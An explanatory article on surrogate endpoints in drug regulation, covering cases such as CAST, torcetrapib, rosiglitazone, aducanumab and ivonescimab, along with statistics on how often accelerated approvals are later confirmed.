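Hospitals began monitoring patients' heart rhythms in the late 1960s, and doctors came to see premature beats, which start too early in the heart's lower chambers, as a warning of fatal rhythms. They treated these beats for two decades without trial evidence, according to *Diagnostic and prognostic significance of premature ventricular complexes*. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's copy of the US government's trial record, *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, reports that 8 to 15% of people who recovered from a heart attack died within a year. About half of those deaths were sudden, presumably because the heart's rhythm had failed, and patients with premature beats were at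 higher risk, so treating the beats seemed reasonable. In the mid-1980s the FDA approved encainide and flecainide, two drugs that suppressed such beats very effectively.

Earlier trials had already given grounds for doubt. Rhythm drugs other than beta-blockers had shown no significant benefit, and in some trials the trend did not favor the drug. But most of these trials were small, and many had not selected patients with frequent premature beats. The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute therefore ran a pilot study of 500 patients between 1982 and 1986. It was too small to measure the drugs' effect on deaths, but the results were encouraging enough to justify a full trial.

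That trial, CAST, began enrolling in June 1987 at 27 centres. The patients had had a heart attack between six days and two years earlier, had at least six premature beats an hour, and had few or no symptoms from them. Doctors first tried the study drugs on each patient and checked the effect with a portable heart monitor. By the end of March 1989 they had tested 2,309 people and found a drug that suppressed the premature beats in 1,727 of them. The investigators randomised only those patients to the active drug or a placebo, so everyone in the drug group had already shown the desired change in the marker.

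The investigators stopped the encainide and flecainide part of the trial in April 1989. *Preliminary report* (1989) lists 56 deaths among 730 patients on the drugs and 22 among 725 on placebo, a risk 2.5 times as high (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5). NEJM Journal Watch (1991) summarised the final count, which was worse.

| Cause of death, after an average of ten months | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
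|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart causes | 17 | 5 |
| Other causes | 3 | 5 |
| All deaths | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

About one extra person died for every 21 treated. Fainting, heart failure and repeat heart attacks were about equally common in both groups, so adding them as markers would still not have revealed the danger.

The usual explanation is that a drug that slows the heart's electrical signal could remove stray beats but also make a fatal rhythm easier to sustain. Heart muscle must recover after each signal before it can fire again. If the signal travels at 0.5 metres a second and recovery takes a quarter of a second, the stretch of recovering muscle behind the signal is 12.5 centimetres long. In a 10-centimetre loop created by scar tissue from a heart attack, the signal runs into muscle that has not recovered and dies out. If a drug slows the signal to 0.3 metres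 a second, the recovering stretch shortens to 7.5 centimetres, and the signal can circle the loop indefinitely, sustaining the fatal rhythm.

Lane and Tinker (2017), in *Have the Findings from Clinical Risk Prediction and Trials Any Key Messages*, add a later shortage of blood to the heart muscle and a build-up of the drug in the body as possible explanations. The investigators wrote that the mechanism was unknown, and the extra deaths from shock after a new heart attack (11 against 3) suggest that slowed signals don't explain all of the harm. The trial also doesn't settle whether suppressing premature beats is useless. It may help a little, with the drugs' other effects doing far more harm.

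The trial continued with a third drug, moricizine, which at first looked safer. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) describes how the investigators changed the entry rules to find patients more likely to have serious arrhythmias. In the first two weeks of treatment, 17 of 665 patients on moricizine died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 3 of 660 patients not taking it, and the investigators stopped this part of the trial too in August 1991. Researchers then tried d-sotalol, which acts on potassium channels rather than sodium channels. Lane and Tinker report that 5.0% of patients on d-sotalol died, compared with 3.1% on placebo, though the trial allowed doses that doctors would now consider dangerous.

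A much smaller trial could have given an early warning. Researchers in Britain gave the heart-rhythm drug lorcainide to 48 people with suspected heart attacks and a placebo to 47. After six weeks, 9 people on lorcainide and 1 on placebo had died. *Outcome based subgroup analysis* points out that the researchers still judged the drug an effective treatment for arrhythmia, because only 2 of 24 patients on it had severe arrhythmias at week six, compared with 13 of 34 on placebo. But they could record heartbeats only in people who were alive and still in the trial. If lorcainide killed the patients with the worst rhythms, it would have improved the marker by removing them from the count. The researchers ran the trial in 1980, attributed the deaths to chance, and did not publish the results until 1993.

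Doctors may since have applied CAST's results too broadly. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a 2026 review, accepts the warning against flecainide after a heart attack but objects that doctors extended it to people with thickened heart muscle or stable coronary disease, whom CAST did not study. In 1989, the CAST investigators said they did not know whether their results applied to other patients.

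### HDL cholesterol and torcetrapib

People with more HDL, the "good" cholesterol, have fewer heart attacks, and HDL particles carry cholesterol away from artery walls. Pfizer's drug torcetrapib raised HDL by blocking a protein that moves cholesterol out of it. In the company's ILLUMINATE trial, 15,067 people at high risk of heart disease took the statin atorvastatin, and half of them also took torcetrapib. After a year, HDL in the torcetrapib group had risen by 72% and LDL, the harmful kind, had fallen by 25%. Pfizer stopped the trial in December 2006 because more people were dying on the drug. In the final count, 93 people in the torcetrapib group had died, compared with 59 in the group taking only atorvastatin, and major cardiovascular events were 25% more frequent with torcetrapib.

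Torcetrapib also raised systolic blood pressure by about 5 points and increased aldosterone, a hormone that makes the body retain salt. The Pfizer-funded investigators thought these side effects might explain the deaths but could not rule out that blocking the protein was itself harmful. If the side effects were to blame, a drug that blocked the protein without causing them might still work.

No regulator had approved torcetrapib, so it harmed only trial volunteers. Because its side effects may explain the deaths, it took trials of other companies' drugs to show that raising HDL was the wrong target. Roche's dalcetrapib raised HDL by about a third with hardly any change in blood pressure, but in a trial of 15,871 people it made no difference to heart attacks or deaths. Eli Lilly's evacetrapib more than doubled HDL in 12,092 people, also without benefit. Merck's anacetrapib reduced coronary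 events by 9%, which the researchers could explain by its effect on LDL and similar particles. People born with a gene variant that raises HDL alone don't have fewer heart attacks either. Ayupova, Solovyeva and colleagues (2025), in *Surrogate Biomarkers in Gene Therapy for Orphan Diseases*, use HDL as their main example of a marker that improved without the expected benefit.

### Rosiglitazone and a borrowed relation

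The case for lowering blood glucose rested partly on a large British trial published in 1998. In people with newly diagnosed type 2 diabetes, intensive treatment with insulin or older tablets called sulphonylureas reduced damage to small blood vessels, mostly in the eyes, by a quarter. The FDA approved rosiglitazone the next year because it lowered glucose. But unlike those treatments, rosiglitazone makes tissues more responsive to insulin, and heart disease kills more people with diabetes than small-vessel damage does. Doctors who expected rosiglitazone to protect the heart were relying on evidence from other drugs and other organs.

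In 2007 the cardiologist Steven Nissen and the statistician Kathy Wolski pooled 42 trials and found that the odds of a heart attack were 43% higher on rosiglitazone, with a confidence interval from 3% to 98%. The manufacturer, GlaxoSmithKline, instead cited RECORD, its own outcome trial of 4,447 people, in which 321 people on rosiglitazone and 323 on older drugs were hospitalized for or died of cardiovascular causes. RECORD did confirm that rosiglitazone increased heart failure, which developed in 61 people on the drug and 29 on the older drugs, probably because rosiglitazone makes the body retain fluid.

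Heneghan and colleagues present rosiglitazone as a plain failure of the marker, since the drug lowered glucose but European regulators later withdrew it over cardiovascular events. The FDA, however, restricted the drug in 2010, then lifted most of the restrictions in 2013 after outside experts re-examined the RECORD trial. Patients and doctors in that trial knew who was taking which drug, which could have affected how they reported events, so the trial does not fully clear rosiglitazone. It is well established that the drug raises the risk of heart failure, but whether it also raises the risk of heart attack is still disputed.

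### Benefits too small or too brief

Bevacizumab blocks VEGF, a protein that tumours use to grow blood vessels. In E2100, a trial of 722 women with advanced breast cancer, researchers tested adding it to the chemotherapy drug paclitaxel. Adding it doubled median progression-free survival, from 5.9 months to 11.8. Median overall survival was 26.7 months with bevacizumab and 25.2 without, a difference that could be due to chance. The FDA's advisers narrowly voted against approval, but the agency granted accelerated approval in February 2008.

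Two more trials combined bevacizumab with other chemotherapy drugs. It delayed tumour growth by only about one to three months, and neither trial found longer survival. The drug also caused high blood pressure, bleeding and, in a few patients, holes in the gut. In November 2011 the FDA withdrew its approval for breast cancer. Genentech, which makes the drug, argued that it worked better with paclitaxel than with the other drugs, and asked to keep the approval while it ran another trial. European regulators partly agreed and left the combination with paclitaxel on the market. Even if Genentech was right, the extra six months without tumour growth in E2100 had come with at most a few weeks of extra life, and nobody had shown that women felt better during those months.

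The FDA faced a harder choice with aducanumab, Biogen's antibody for Alzheimer's disease. The drug clears plaques, which are clumps of a protein called amyloid that build up in patients' brains. Rare mutations that increase amyloid cause the disease early in life. Biogen ran two trials of the same design, EMERGE and ENGAGE, with about 1,640 people in each. It stopped both in March 2019 because an interim analysis suggested they would fail. When more data came in, the two trials had conflicting results.

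| Average worsening over 18 months on an 18-point scale | Placebo | High dose |
|---|---|---|
| EMERGE | 1.74 | 1.35 |
| ENGAGE | 1.56 | 1.59 |

The drug removed plaque in both EMERGE and ENGAGE. Biogen attributed the trials' conflicting results to a change it made to the dosing rules partway through, which left fewer people in ENGAGE on the full high dose for long enough. That is possible, but Biogen looked for the explanation after seeing the results. Ten of the FDA's eleven outside advisers said that EMERGE could not count as the main evidence that the drug worked, and the other was uncertain. The agency approved the drug anyway in June 2021, based on the plaque removal. About 35% of people on the high dose had swelling in the brain, usually without symptoms. In January 2024, Biogen abandoned the drug and its confirmatory trial to put its resources elsewhere, so the conflict between the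 two earlier trials will remain unresolved.

Results for another antibody, lecanemab, partly support using amyloid as a marker. Ayupova and colleagues note that the FDA first approved the drug because it cleared amyloid, and gave it full approval after a further trial was complete. In that trial of 1,795 people, those on lecanemab worsened by 0.45 points less on an 18-point scale over 18 months than those on placebo. Removing amyloid seems to slow the disease, but plaque scans cannot show whether patients and their families would notice a difference that small.

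### Makena and an effect that did not repeat

Babies born early are more likely to die or fall seriously ill, so a drug that prevents early birth should help them. In a trial published in 2003, researchers gave weekly injections of a synthetic hormone, hydroxyprogesterone caproate, to pregnant women who had already had a preterm birth. Of the women on the hormone, 36% gave birth before 37 weeks, compared with 55% on placebo. The trial, with 463 women, was too small to establish whether their babies did better. The FDA approved the drug in February 2011 under the name Makena, on condition that the company test whether it benefited babies.

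The second trial, PROLONG, enrolled 1,708 women. Births before 35 weeks were about as common on the drug (11.0%) as on placebo (11.5%), and about 5% of babies in each group had a serious complication or died. Covis Pharma, which owned the drug by then, argued that most of the women came from Russia and Ukraine and were at lower risk than those in the first trial. It wanted to keep the drug available for women at high risk. The FDA withdrew approval of the drug in April 2023, twelve years after granting it.

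The PROLONG trial did not really test Makena's surrogate endpoint, early birth, although the drug is often listed among the failures of surrogate endpoints. Because the drug did not reduce early births, the trial could not show whether reducing them would have helped the babies. The error was more likely in the first trial, where the placebo group had far more early births than the researchers had planned for. An approval based on a marker in one small trial can fail because the marker is poor or because the trial's result was due to chance, and guarding against each requires different evidence.

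### Markers that held up

HIV research produced the clearest success with a surrogate marker, but only after an earlier marker, the CD4 cell count, proved unreliable. Didanosine had been approved on the basis of CD4 counts. Concorde, an Anglo-French trial, tested whether people with HIV but no symptoms should start zidovudine immediately or wait until they fell ill. Those who started immediately had higher CD4 counts for years, but their three-year survival was 92%, compared with 94% for those who waited.

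Researchers then learned to measure viral load, the amount of virus in the blood. In a trial of 1,156 people with advanced infection, adding the drug indinavir to two older ones suppressed the virus much further and cut the rate of AIDS or death from 11% to 6%. Ayupova and colleagues describe a fall in viral load as a reliable predictor of slower disease. The virus causes the illness, so a drug that permanently suppresses it removes the cause, whereas CD4 cells are one of the things the virus damages. Duration also matters, because zidovudine alone worked only until the virus became resistant, and an early reading could not be used to predict how long the effect would last.

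Blood pressure has held up as a marker in trials of several classes of drug. In one American trial of 4,736 people over 60, a diuretic cut strokes over five years from 8.2 to 5.2 per 100 people. Heneghan and colleagues count blood pressure among the well-established markers. But it isn't safe to assume that every drug that lowers it is equally good. In 2000, researchers stopped one part of a large trial comparing drugs because people on doxazosin, which relaxes blood vessels, were developing heart failure at twice the rate of those on a diuretic. Doxazosin had lowered blood pressure almost as much as the diuretic.

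The turning point for LDL cholesterol came in 1994, with a Scandinavian trial of simvastatin in 4,444 people with heart disease. The drug lowered LDL by 35%, and over about five years 182 people on it died, compared with 256 on placebo. Statins also reduce inflammation, so sceptics could reasonably ask whether the benefit came from lowering LDL. Later trials addressed this doubt by testing drugs that lower LDL in other ways. Ezetimibe, which blocks the absorption of cholesterol from the gut, reduced cardiovascular events from 34.7% to 32.7% over seven years in patients already taking a statin, a small gain but roughly what would be expected from the fall in LDL. Lowering LDL still doesn't guarantee a benefit, since torcetrapib lowered it by a quarter and more people died.

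Imatinib treats chronic myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer in which two chromosomes swap pieces and create a gene that makes white cells multiply. The drug blocks the protein made from that gene. The marker of its effect is the share of bone-marrow cells that still carry the abnormal chromosome. The FDA gave imatinib accelerated approval in May 2001. A trial of 1,106 newly diagnosed patients compared it with the previous treatment, interferon with chemotherapy. After 18 months, doctors could find no abnormal cells in 76% of patients on imatinib and 15% of those on the older treatment.

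That trial could not show clearly whether imatinib lengthens life, because about two-thirds of the comparison group switched to it. The evidence that it does comes mostly from comparison with earlier patients. In the imatinib group, 83% were alive after ten years, while about half of earlier patients on interferon died within roughly six. Such comparisons are usually weak evidence, but ordinary improvements in care could hardly explain a gap that large.

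In each of these cases the marker lies close to the cause of the disease, and the drugs' other effects are small compared with the benefit. Biology alone would not have been enough to identify these cases in advance, because there was also a good biological case for premature heartbeats and HDL, which failed as markers.

### Benefits the marker missed

Markers can also make a good drug look poor. In a trial of 582 people with lung cancer that had returned after chemotherapy, those given the checkpoint inhibitor nivolumab survived a median of 12.2 months, compared with 9.4 on the chemotherapy drug docetaxel, and the hazard ratio for death was 0.73. Yet median progression-free survival was shorter on nivolumab, at 2.3 months compared with 4.2, and a committee looking only at those two figures would have rejected the drug. Nivolumab controlled tumours for a long time in a minority of patients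 but did little for the rest. Median progression-free survival barely reflects that minority, because it depends on when the first half of patients get worse.

Beta-blockers are an older example. When CAST began, they were the only rhythm drugs known to reduce deaths after a heart attack. According to the trial's official record, their other actions may have mattered more than their effect on rhythm. For years doctors also withheld them from patients with heart failure because they weaken the heartbeat at first, but trials later found that they helped these patients despite that early effect. In one trial of 2,647 patients, 11.8% of those on the beta-blocker bisoprolol died, compared with 17.3% of those on placebo.

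Cases where a marker fails to show a drug's real benefit are much harder to find. Nivolumab's makers had planned to measure survival regardless of what the scans showed. But a company that sees no change in the marker will usually drop the drug, and then nobody runs the trial that would have proved the marker wrong.

### Ivonescimab and the survival requirement

The FDA had to weigh both kinds of mistake in November 2026, when it refused to approve ivonescimab for a form of lung cancer. Ivonescimab is an antibody that blocks both VEGF, the target of bevacizumab, and PD-1, the target of nivolumab and pembrolizumab. The Chinese company Akeso invented it, and Summit Therapeutics holds the US rights. Summit's application was based on the HARMONi trial, in patients whose tumours had an EGFR mutation and had grown despite treatment with an EGFR-targeted drug. Two other trials compared ivonescimab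 with pembrolizumab in patients who had not yet been treated for advanced disease.

| Trial | Comparison | Median progression-free survival | Median overall survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| HARMONi | Ivonescimab or placebo, each with chemotherapy | 6.8 v 4.4 months | 16.8 v 14.0 months; not significant |
| HARMONi-2 | Ivonescimab or pembrolizumab | 11.1 v 5.8 months | 30.8 v 22.6 months; significant |
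| HARMONi-3, squamous tumours | Ivonescimab or pembrolizumab, each with chemotherapy | 10.4 v 6.4 months | Not yet final |

In HARMONi, the hazard ratio for death was 0.79 (confidence interval 0.62 to 1.01), according to EconoTimes' *Summit Says FDA Rejected Ivonescimab Application Over Survival Evidence* (2026). The p-value, the chance of a difference at least this large if the drug had no effect on survival, was 0.057, just above the usual limit of 0.05. According to Summit, the FDA said that without a significant gain in survival, the company had not shown that the drug worked, and that slower tumour growth alone did not outweigh the risks.

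Before refusing the application, the FDA had told Summit that a significant survival benefit was necessary in this setting, according to a company statement reproduced in Onco This Week's *BLA submission planned in Q4 2025 for Ivonescimab*. Summit applied anyway, citing the limits of these patients' existing treatments. Pharmaphorum's *FDA won't approve Summit, Akeso's ivonescimab* (2026) reports that Summit also thought the survival results were improving as it followed Western patients for longer. By June 2026, the hazard ratio for all patients was 0.76, with a p-value of 0.015.

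This result is weaker than it looks, because testing again after a trial misses its planned test gives chance a second opportunity to produce a positive result, so the usual significance threshold no longer applies. The Chinese news agency 财联社 reported in *FDA发出CRL，依沃西单抗美国上市受阻* (2026) that the ratio among Western patients was also 0.76, but with an interval from 0.52 to 1.10.

The trial's geography also made the marker harder to trust. Nexithon Technologies' *Ivonescimab beat Keytruda by four months, weeks after an FDA rejection* (2026), which describes a redacted copy of the FDA's letter, reports that 257 of the 275 cases of progression or death in the supporting analysis were in China, where sites had enrolled their patients before those in North America and Europe opened. The article identifies this imbalance as the agency's central complaint, whereas Summit's account gives survival as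 the reason. The two objections are compatible, because with so few Western events the FDA could not easily tell whether even the effect on tumour growth would hold for American patients.

The evidence for ivonescimab is stronger than the refusal suggests. HARMONi's results are compatible with a death rate between 38% lower and 1% higher, and patients on the drug lived longer in HARMONi-2, which Akeso ran in China. secwatch.observer's *Ivonescimab HARMONi-2 shows OS benefit* (2026) reports a hazard ratio of 0.73 for that trial, with an interval from 0.57 to 0.95. But the HARMONi patients had a different form of the disease, with EGFR mutations, and immunotherapy has rarely worked in such tumours. *Rapidly evolving therapeutic advances for classical EGFR-mutant NSCLC* calls the gain in HARMONi modest and comparable to that from drugs that block VEGF alone. If blocking VEGF accounts for most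 of the gain, bevacizumab's history in breast cancer is a reason to wait for survival data.

The FDA still accepts progression-free survival as grounds for approval. Nine days after Summit announced the refusal, the agency approved bezuclastinib with sunitinib for a rare tumour of the digestive tract because the combination delayed progression from 9.2 to 16.5 months. Nexithon Technologies attributes the different decisions to those patients having few alternatives and to the larger effect. The timing of survival results probably matters too. Palbociclib won full approval before survival results were available and kept it when they showed no clear gain. Ivonescimab had a better hazard ratio for death than palbociclib, but the FDA knew before deciding that the drug had missed its survival target.

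On 30 November Summit announced the first HARMONi-3 results. Ivonescimab reduced the risk of progression or death by 30% compared with pembrolizumab, but for survival the company could report only a "favorable trend" (Gardner, 2026, *Summit shares rebound with frontline lung cancer data*). About 60% of the 603 patients came from North America and Europe, which addresses much of the complaint about geography. Serious treatment-related side effects occurred in 30.6% of patients on ivonescimab and 23.1% of those on pembrolizumab. Summit has not committed to applying for approval based on these results and says it will discuss them with regulators.

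### Why famous cases cannot give a failure rate

One good trial can prove that a marker can fail, as CAST did for a marker that most heart specialists trusted. Follow-up work can sometimes identify the cause, as trials of the later HDL drugs did. But the cases above can't be counted to get a failure rate. People remember CAST because its result was a shock, and they seldom write about drugs that worked as their markers predicted. Researchers are also more likely to run a large outcome trial when they already doubt a drug, and companies rarely run one for a drug that left the marker unchanged. Estimating how often markers fail would require following every drug that regulators approved on the basis of a marker, including those whose confirmatory trials never finished.

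## How often drugs approved on markers are later confirmed

Researchers have followed nearly all the cancer drugs that received accelerated approval in the United States. The share later confirmed depends on what counts as confirmation. In *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines*, Tibau, Hwang and colleagues (2025) traced 166 such approvals from 1992 to 2022, counting each use of a drug separately. By August 2024 the FDA had converted 102 of them (61%) to regular approval, but confirmatory trials had shown that patients lived longer for only 34 (20%).

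The two figures differ partly because some trials could not have detected longer survival and partly because the FDA often accepted a second marker as confirmation.

### How strong the evidence for the markers is

Before approving a drug on a marker, a regulator would ideally know how well effects on that marker had predicted effects on the outcome in earlier trials. The epidemiologist Joshua Wallach and his team searched for meta-analyses, which pool the results of many trials, on 37 markers for chronic diseases other than cancer from the FDA's published table of accepted markers. They found none for 22 of the 37 (Craven, 2024, *Study: Many non-oncologic surrogate markers lack meta-analyses linking them to outcomes*). The meta-analyses for the other 15 covered 109 pairs of a marker and an outcome. Only 59 of those pairs had an R² for the trial-level association, and the evidence was strong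 for ten.

Joseph Ross, the senior author, gave two examples of strong markers: the volume of air that people with chronic lung disease can blow out in one second, and the amount of protein in the urine of people with certain kidney diseases. A marker without a meta-analysis may still be good, since individual trials may support it. But the FDA accepts most of the markers in the study for regular approval, which does not require a confirmatory trial afterward. Wallach wants the agency to publish a summary of the evidence beside each marker, or to state that there is none (Jordan, 2024, *Analysis Suggests Additional Evidence Necessary for Surrogate Markers*).

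Cancer researchers have more meta-analyses, but these mostly show a weak link between markers and survival. Kemp and Prasad (2017), in *Surrogate endpoints in oncology*, summarise a 2015 review of 65 pairings of a marker with overall survival. The correlation between a treatment's effect on the marker and its effect on survival was low (0.7 or less) in 34 pairings, medium in 16 and high (at least 0.85) in 15. Only five of the 36 meta-analyses in the review searched exhaustively for trials, and in those five the researchers could get data from just 352 of 684 relevant trials. If companies publish survival results more readily when they agree with the marker, the true correlations are lower than those reported.

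The same marker can be a strong surrogate in one setting and a weak one in another. The table's figures for colon cancer and pathological complete response come from Kemp and Prasad, and the rest are based on the reviews by Buyse, DeMets and their colleagues.

| Marker | Setting | Trials | Variation in survival effects explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease-free survival | Colon cancer, after surgery | 15 | 90% |
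| Disease-free survival | Early HER2-positive breast cancer | 8 | 85% |
| Progression-free survival | Advanced colorectal cancer | 22 | 46% |
| Pathological complete response | Breast cancer, drugs before surgery | 12 | 24% |
| Progression-free survival | Checkpoint inhibitors, various cancers | 24 | 18% |

The FDA often accepts a marker before anyone has measured how well it correlates with survival. *FDA Acceptance of Surrogate End Points for Cancer Drug Approval* (Chen, Haslam and Prasad, 2020) found 194 approvals between 1992 and 2019 that relied on tumour response or progression-free survival. In 64 of them, the agency was using the marker for the first time in that type of cancer. The marker had no documented correlation with survival in 39 of those 64, and a high correlation in only three. Some of this is unavoidable, because nobody can measure the correlation until several drugs have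 gone through survival trials.

### Germany's numerical test

Germany's Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care (IQWiG), which assesses the benefits of drugs, has proposed numerical limits for deciding when a marker is good enough. In IQWiG's *Validity of surrogate endpoints in oncology* (2011), the test applies to R, the correlation across trials between effects on the marker and effects on the outcome:

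- The marker is valid if the lower end of R's 95% confidence interval is at least 0.85.
- It is invalid if the upper end is 0.7 or less.
- Anything else leaves its validity unclear.

The test is much harder to pass than it looks because it uses the interval. Suppose 15 trials give a correlation of 0.90. By a standard approximation, the interval runs from 0.72 to 0.97, so the marker's validity is unclear. Raising the lower end to 0.85 with the same correlation would take 86 trials. If the correlation were 0.95, 15 trials would be just enough.

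When a marker's validity is unclear, IQWiG still allows a conclusion if the drug's effect on the marker is large enough that its whole confidence interval lies beyond the surrogate threshold effect. If that threshold is a hazard ratio of 0.62, as in the earlier example, a drug with a ratio of 0.55 and an interval from 0.48 to 0.63 narrowly fails. An 80% interval that lies beyond the threshold can support a weaker conclusion.

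IQWiG also grades the quality of the studies behind the correlation. It found two studies of disease-free survival in early colon cancer, and both reported a high correlation, but it judged them unreliable and did not accept the marker as proven. DeMets and colleagues accept the same marker for fluorouracil-based drugs. They agree with IQWiG on the size of the association, but IQWiG wants better evidence that it is real.

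Buch and Schönstein, two statisticians at the drug company Boehringer Ingelheim, argue in *Evaluation of surrogate validation approaches accepted in German health technology assessment* (2025) that the German standard is unrealistic for new drugs. They simulated a marker whose effects correlated at 0.85 with effects on survival. With five trials of 1,000 patients each, and hazard ratios of 0.7 for both the marker and survival, the threshold method proved a benefit only about 40% of the time. The company would gain from looser rules, but the arithmetic is sound, and new drugs typically have five trials or fewer. The result also means that a regulator with five trials does not yet know whether the marker works.

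### What became of the approvals

Researchers can track what happens after each approval without first validating the marker. According to Cancer Health, Ian Liu and colleagues examined 129 cancer uses that received accelerated approval between 2013 and 2023. The FDA had converted 48 to regular approval, 19 of them because patients lived longer. Many of the others were too recent to judge, so the 46 approvals with over five years of follow-up are more informative. Confirmatory trials had shown a clinical benefit for 20 of them.

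*An empirical analysis of overall survival in drug approvals* (Elbaz, Haslam and Prasad, 2024) covers 392 accelerated and regular approvals from 2006 to early 2023. Researchers later tested survival for 147 of the approvals that had relied on a marker and were still on the market. They found a benefit in 38 and did not find one in 109. Another 130 had no randomised survival results. Elbaz and colleagues counted a drug as a success if at least one randomised trial for the same use was positive, and they put the 28 withdrawn approvals in a separate group. Both choices raise the success rate.

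Outside cancer, fewer approvals have reached a decision. Craven (2025), in *Study: Most nononcology accelerated approval pivotal trials use surrogate endpoints*, describes 50 products, including 12 vaccines, that received accelerated approval between 2013 and 2024. The FDA had converted 19 to full approval and withdrawn three, and 28 were still awaiting a decision. Companies typically had more than four and a half years to submit their confirmatory results, so a pending decision is not necessarily a sign of failure.

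| Approvals | Test of success | Number that passed |
|---|---|---|
| 166 accelerated, cancer, 1992–2022 | Regular approval | 102 (61%) |
| The same 166 | Longer survival in the confirmatory trial | 34 (20%) |
| 46 accelerated, cancer, followed for over five years | Clinical benefit in a confirmatory trial | 20 (43%) |
| 147 accelerated or regular, cancer, later tested for survival | Longer survival in any randomised trial | 38 (26%) |
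| 50 accelerated, outside cancer, 2013–2024 | Regular approval | 19 (38%) |

The conversion rate also depends on whether undecided approvals are counted. *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval* covers almost the same cancer approvals as Tibau and colleagues, and reports that 23% of those with a decision were withdrawn. The implied conversion rate of 77% excludes 34 approvals still awaiting a decision, and slow cases tend to have disappointing results.

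These percentages don't measure how often markers mislead. A trial without a significant survival gain may have been too small to detect one, but the studies also leave out any good drugs that companies abandoned because the marker did not move. Benefits other than survival matter too. Tibau and colleagues scored 98 of the confirmatory trials on a European scale that combines survival, tumour control, side effects and quality of life. Of these, 46 showed a high benefit and 23 a low one.

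### Confirmation by another marker

The FDA often accepts an effect on a marker as confirmation. Of the 48 cancer conversions to regular approval in Liu's study, 29 were not based on survival. Outside cancer, ten of the 19 conversions relied on surrogate measures, and for seven products the confirmatory trial used the same endpoint as the original trial.

A second marker can still provide useful information. Most accelerated approvals for cancer drugs come from single-arm trials, which give every patient the drug and count how many tumours shrink. If a randomised trial then finds slower tumour growth, it shows that the drug holds back tumours for longer than the comparison treatment, but it doesn't test whether slower growth leads to longer survival. Suppose effects on tumour response correlate at 0.7 with effects on progression-free survival, which in turn correlate at 0.7 with effects on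 overall survival. If response is related to survival only through progression, their correlation is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. Effects on response then explain about half the variation in effects on progression but only about a quarter of the variation in effects on survival.

Conversion also tends to end research into whether a drug benefits patients. Liu told Craven that the FDA cannot demand further trials of benefit after conversion, and that companies have little reason to run a trial that might fail.

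For many drugs, the FDA never asks for confirmation, because it gives regular approval based on a marker from the start. Brian Shkabari and colleagues studied 385 approvals of drugs for solid tumours in adults between 2006 and 2025, and found that most of the recent approvals that relied on markers were regular ones (Al-Faruque, 2026, *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology*).

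| Share of approvals | 2006–2010 | 2021–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Main endpoint: overall survival | 40.0% | 18.7% |
| Main endpoint: progression-free survival | 36.7% | 32.9% |
| Main endpoint: response rate | 10.0% | 42.6% |
| Evidence from a single-arm trial | 12.9% | 37.2% |

Shkabari and colleagues object that regular approval based on a marker removes the "safety net" of a confirmatory trial. The FDA was already granting such approvals between 2009 and 2014, when, by Kemp and Prasad's count, it gave 30 regular and 25 accelerated cancer approvals on markers. Since then, tumour response has become the most common endpoint, although it usually predicts survival less well than progression does.

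The shift probably happened partly because companies now develop more drugs for small groups of patients with a particular mutation, in whom large survival trials are difficult. Survival has remained a more common endpoint in cancers where patients die sooner. *Evaluating Food and Drug Administration approved gastrointestinal cancer drugs* found that only 41.8% of the trials behind approvals since 2006 in stomach, bowel and other digestive cancers used surrogate endpoints. The median survival gain was 2.1 months, so a trial that measures survival may still lead to approval of a drug with a small benefit.

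### Slow confirmation and shrinking effects

Among cancer drugs that the FDA converted from accelerated to regular approval, Tibau and colleagues found a median wait of 2.2 years for drugs that lengthened life and 3.7 years for the others. Conversion took 4.6 years for drugs that carried the FDA's most serious safety warning and 2.9 years for drugs without one. The largest difference was between drugs whose confirmatory trial was already under way at approval, which took 2.8 years, and those whose trial was not, which took 5.6 years.

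Arithmetic explains part of this. For a trial with two equal groups to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect on survival, it needs roughly

number of deaths = (5.6 ÷ logarithm of the hazard ratio)².

A trial needs about 120 deaths to detect a hazard ratio of 0.6 and about 630 to detect one of 0.8, so a trial of the weaker drug takes longer even if the company works just as hard. Companies may also hurry when they expect good results. In either case, a long wait for results should lower a doctor's confidence in a drug, though it doesn't prove that the drug is useless.

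Some companies also miss their deadlines for confirmatory trials. Kaltenboeck and colleagues cite a 2022 report by government inspectors, which found that trials were behind schedule for 35 of the 104 drugs that still had confirmatory trials to finish. The lymphoma drug pralatrexate received accelerated approval in 2009, and its new confirmatory trial will not finish until 2030. Once doctors could prescribe the drug, patients had less reason to join a trial in which they might not get it.

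Approval trials may also overstate a drug's effect on the marker itself. Wallach, Ciani and colleagues (2018), in *Comparison of treatment effect sizes from pivotal and postapproval trials*, matched the trials that had won approval for 27 drugs with later trials of the same drugs and markers. In the 12 pairs where the marker was an event or a yes-or-no result, such as whether a virus had become undetectable, the odds ratio was on average 1.5 times as large in the approval trial as in the later one (95% confidence interval 1.01 to 2.23). At that rate, an odds ratio of 3 before approval would become 2 afterwards. In the 31 pairs with a continuous marker, such as blood pressure, there was no difference on average.

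A drop like this is expected when companies and regulators select the best results. Suppose ten equally good drugs each go through one trial. By luck, some trials show a larger effect than the true one, and those drugs are the most likely to win approval. A second trial isn't selected for its result, so the measured effect shrinks. But the evidence for a drop here is thin. When Wallach and colleagues kept only the pairs with the same marker, dose and comparison treatment, the ratio fell to 1.21, with an interval from 0.89 to 1.64. Only two of the 27 approvals were for cancer, so the study provides little evidence about tumour response. It also mainly tested whether effects on markers repeat, since only three drugs had later trials of outcomes that matter to patients.

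### How much time markers save

The argument for accepting these errors is that patients get good drugs sooner. In *Estimation of Study Time Reduction Using Surrogate End Points*, Chen, Joshi and colleagues (2019) measured the time saved across 188 cancer approvals from 2006 to 2017. For each, they counted the months from the first patient's enrolment to the analysis that supported approval.

| Endpoint | Median length of trial | Time saved compared with survival, after adjustment |
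|---|---|---|
| Response rate | 25 months | 19 months |
| Progression-free survival | 31 months | 11 months |
| Overall survival | 33 months | – |

The raw difference between trials that measured progression-free survival and those that measured overall survival is only two months, but the overall-survival trials recruited faster and more often enrolled patients with advanced disease, who die sooner. The adjusted figures account for differences in recruitment speed and stage of treatment.

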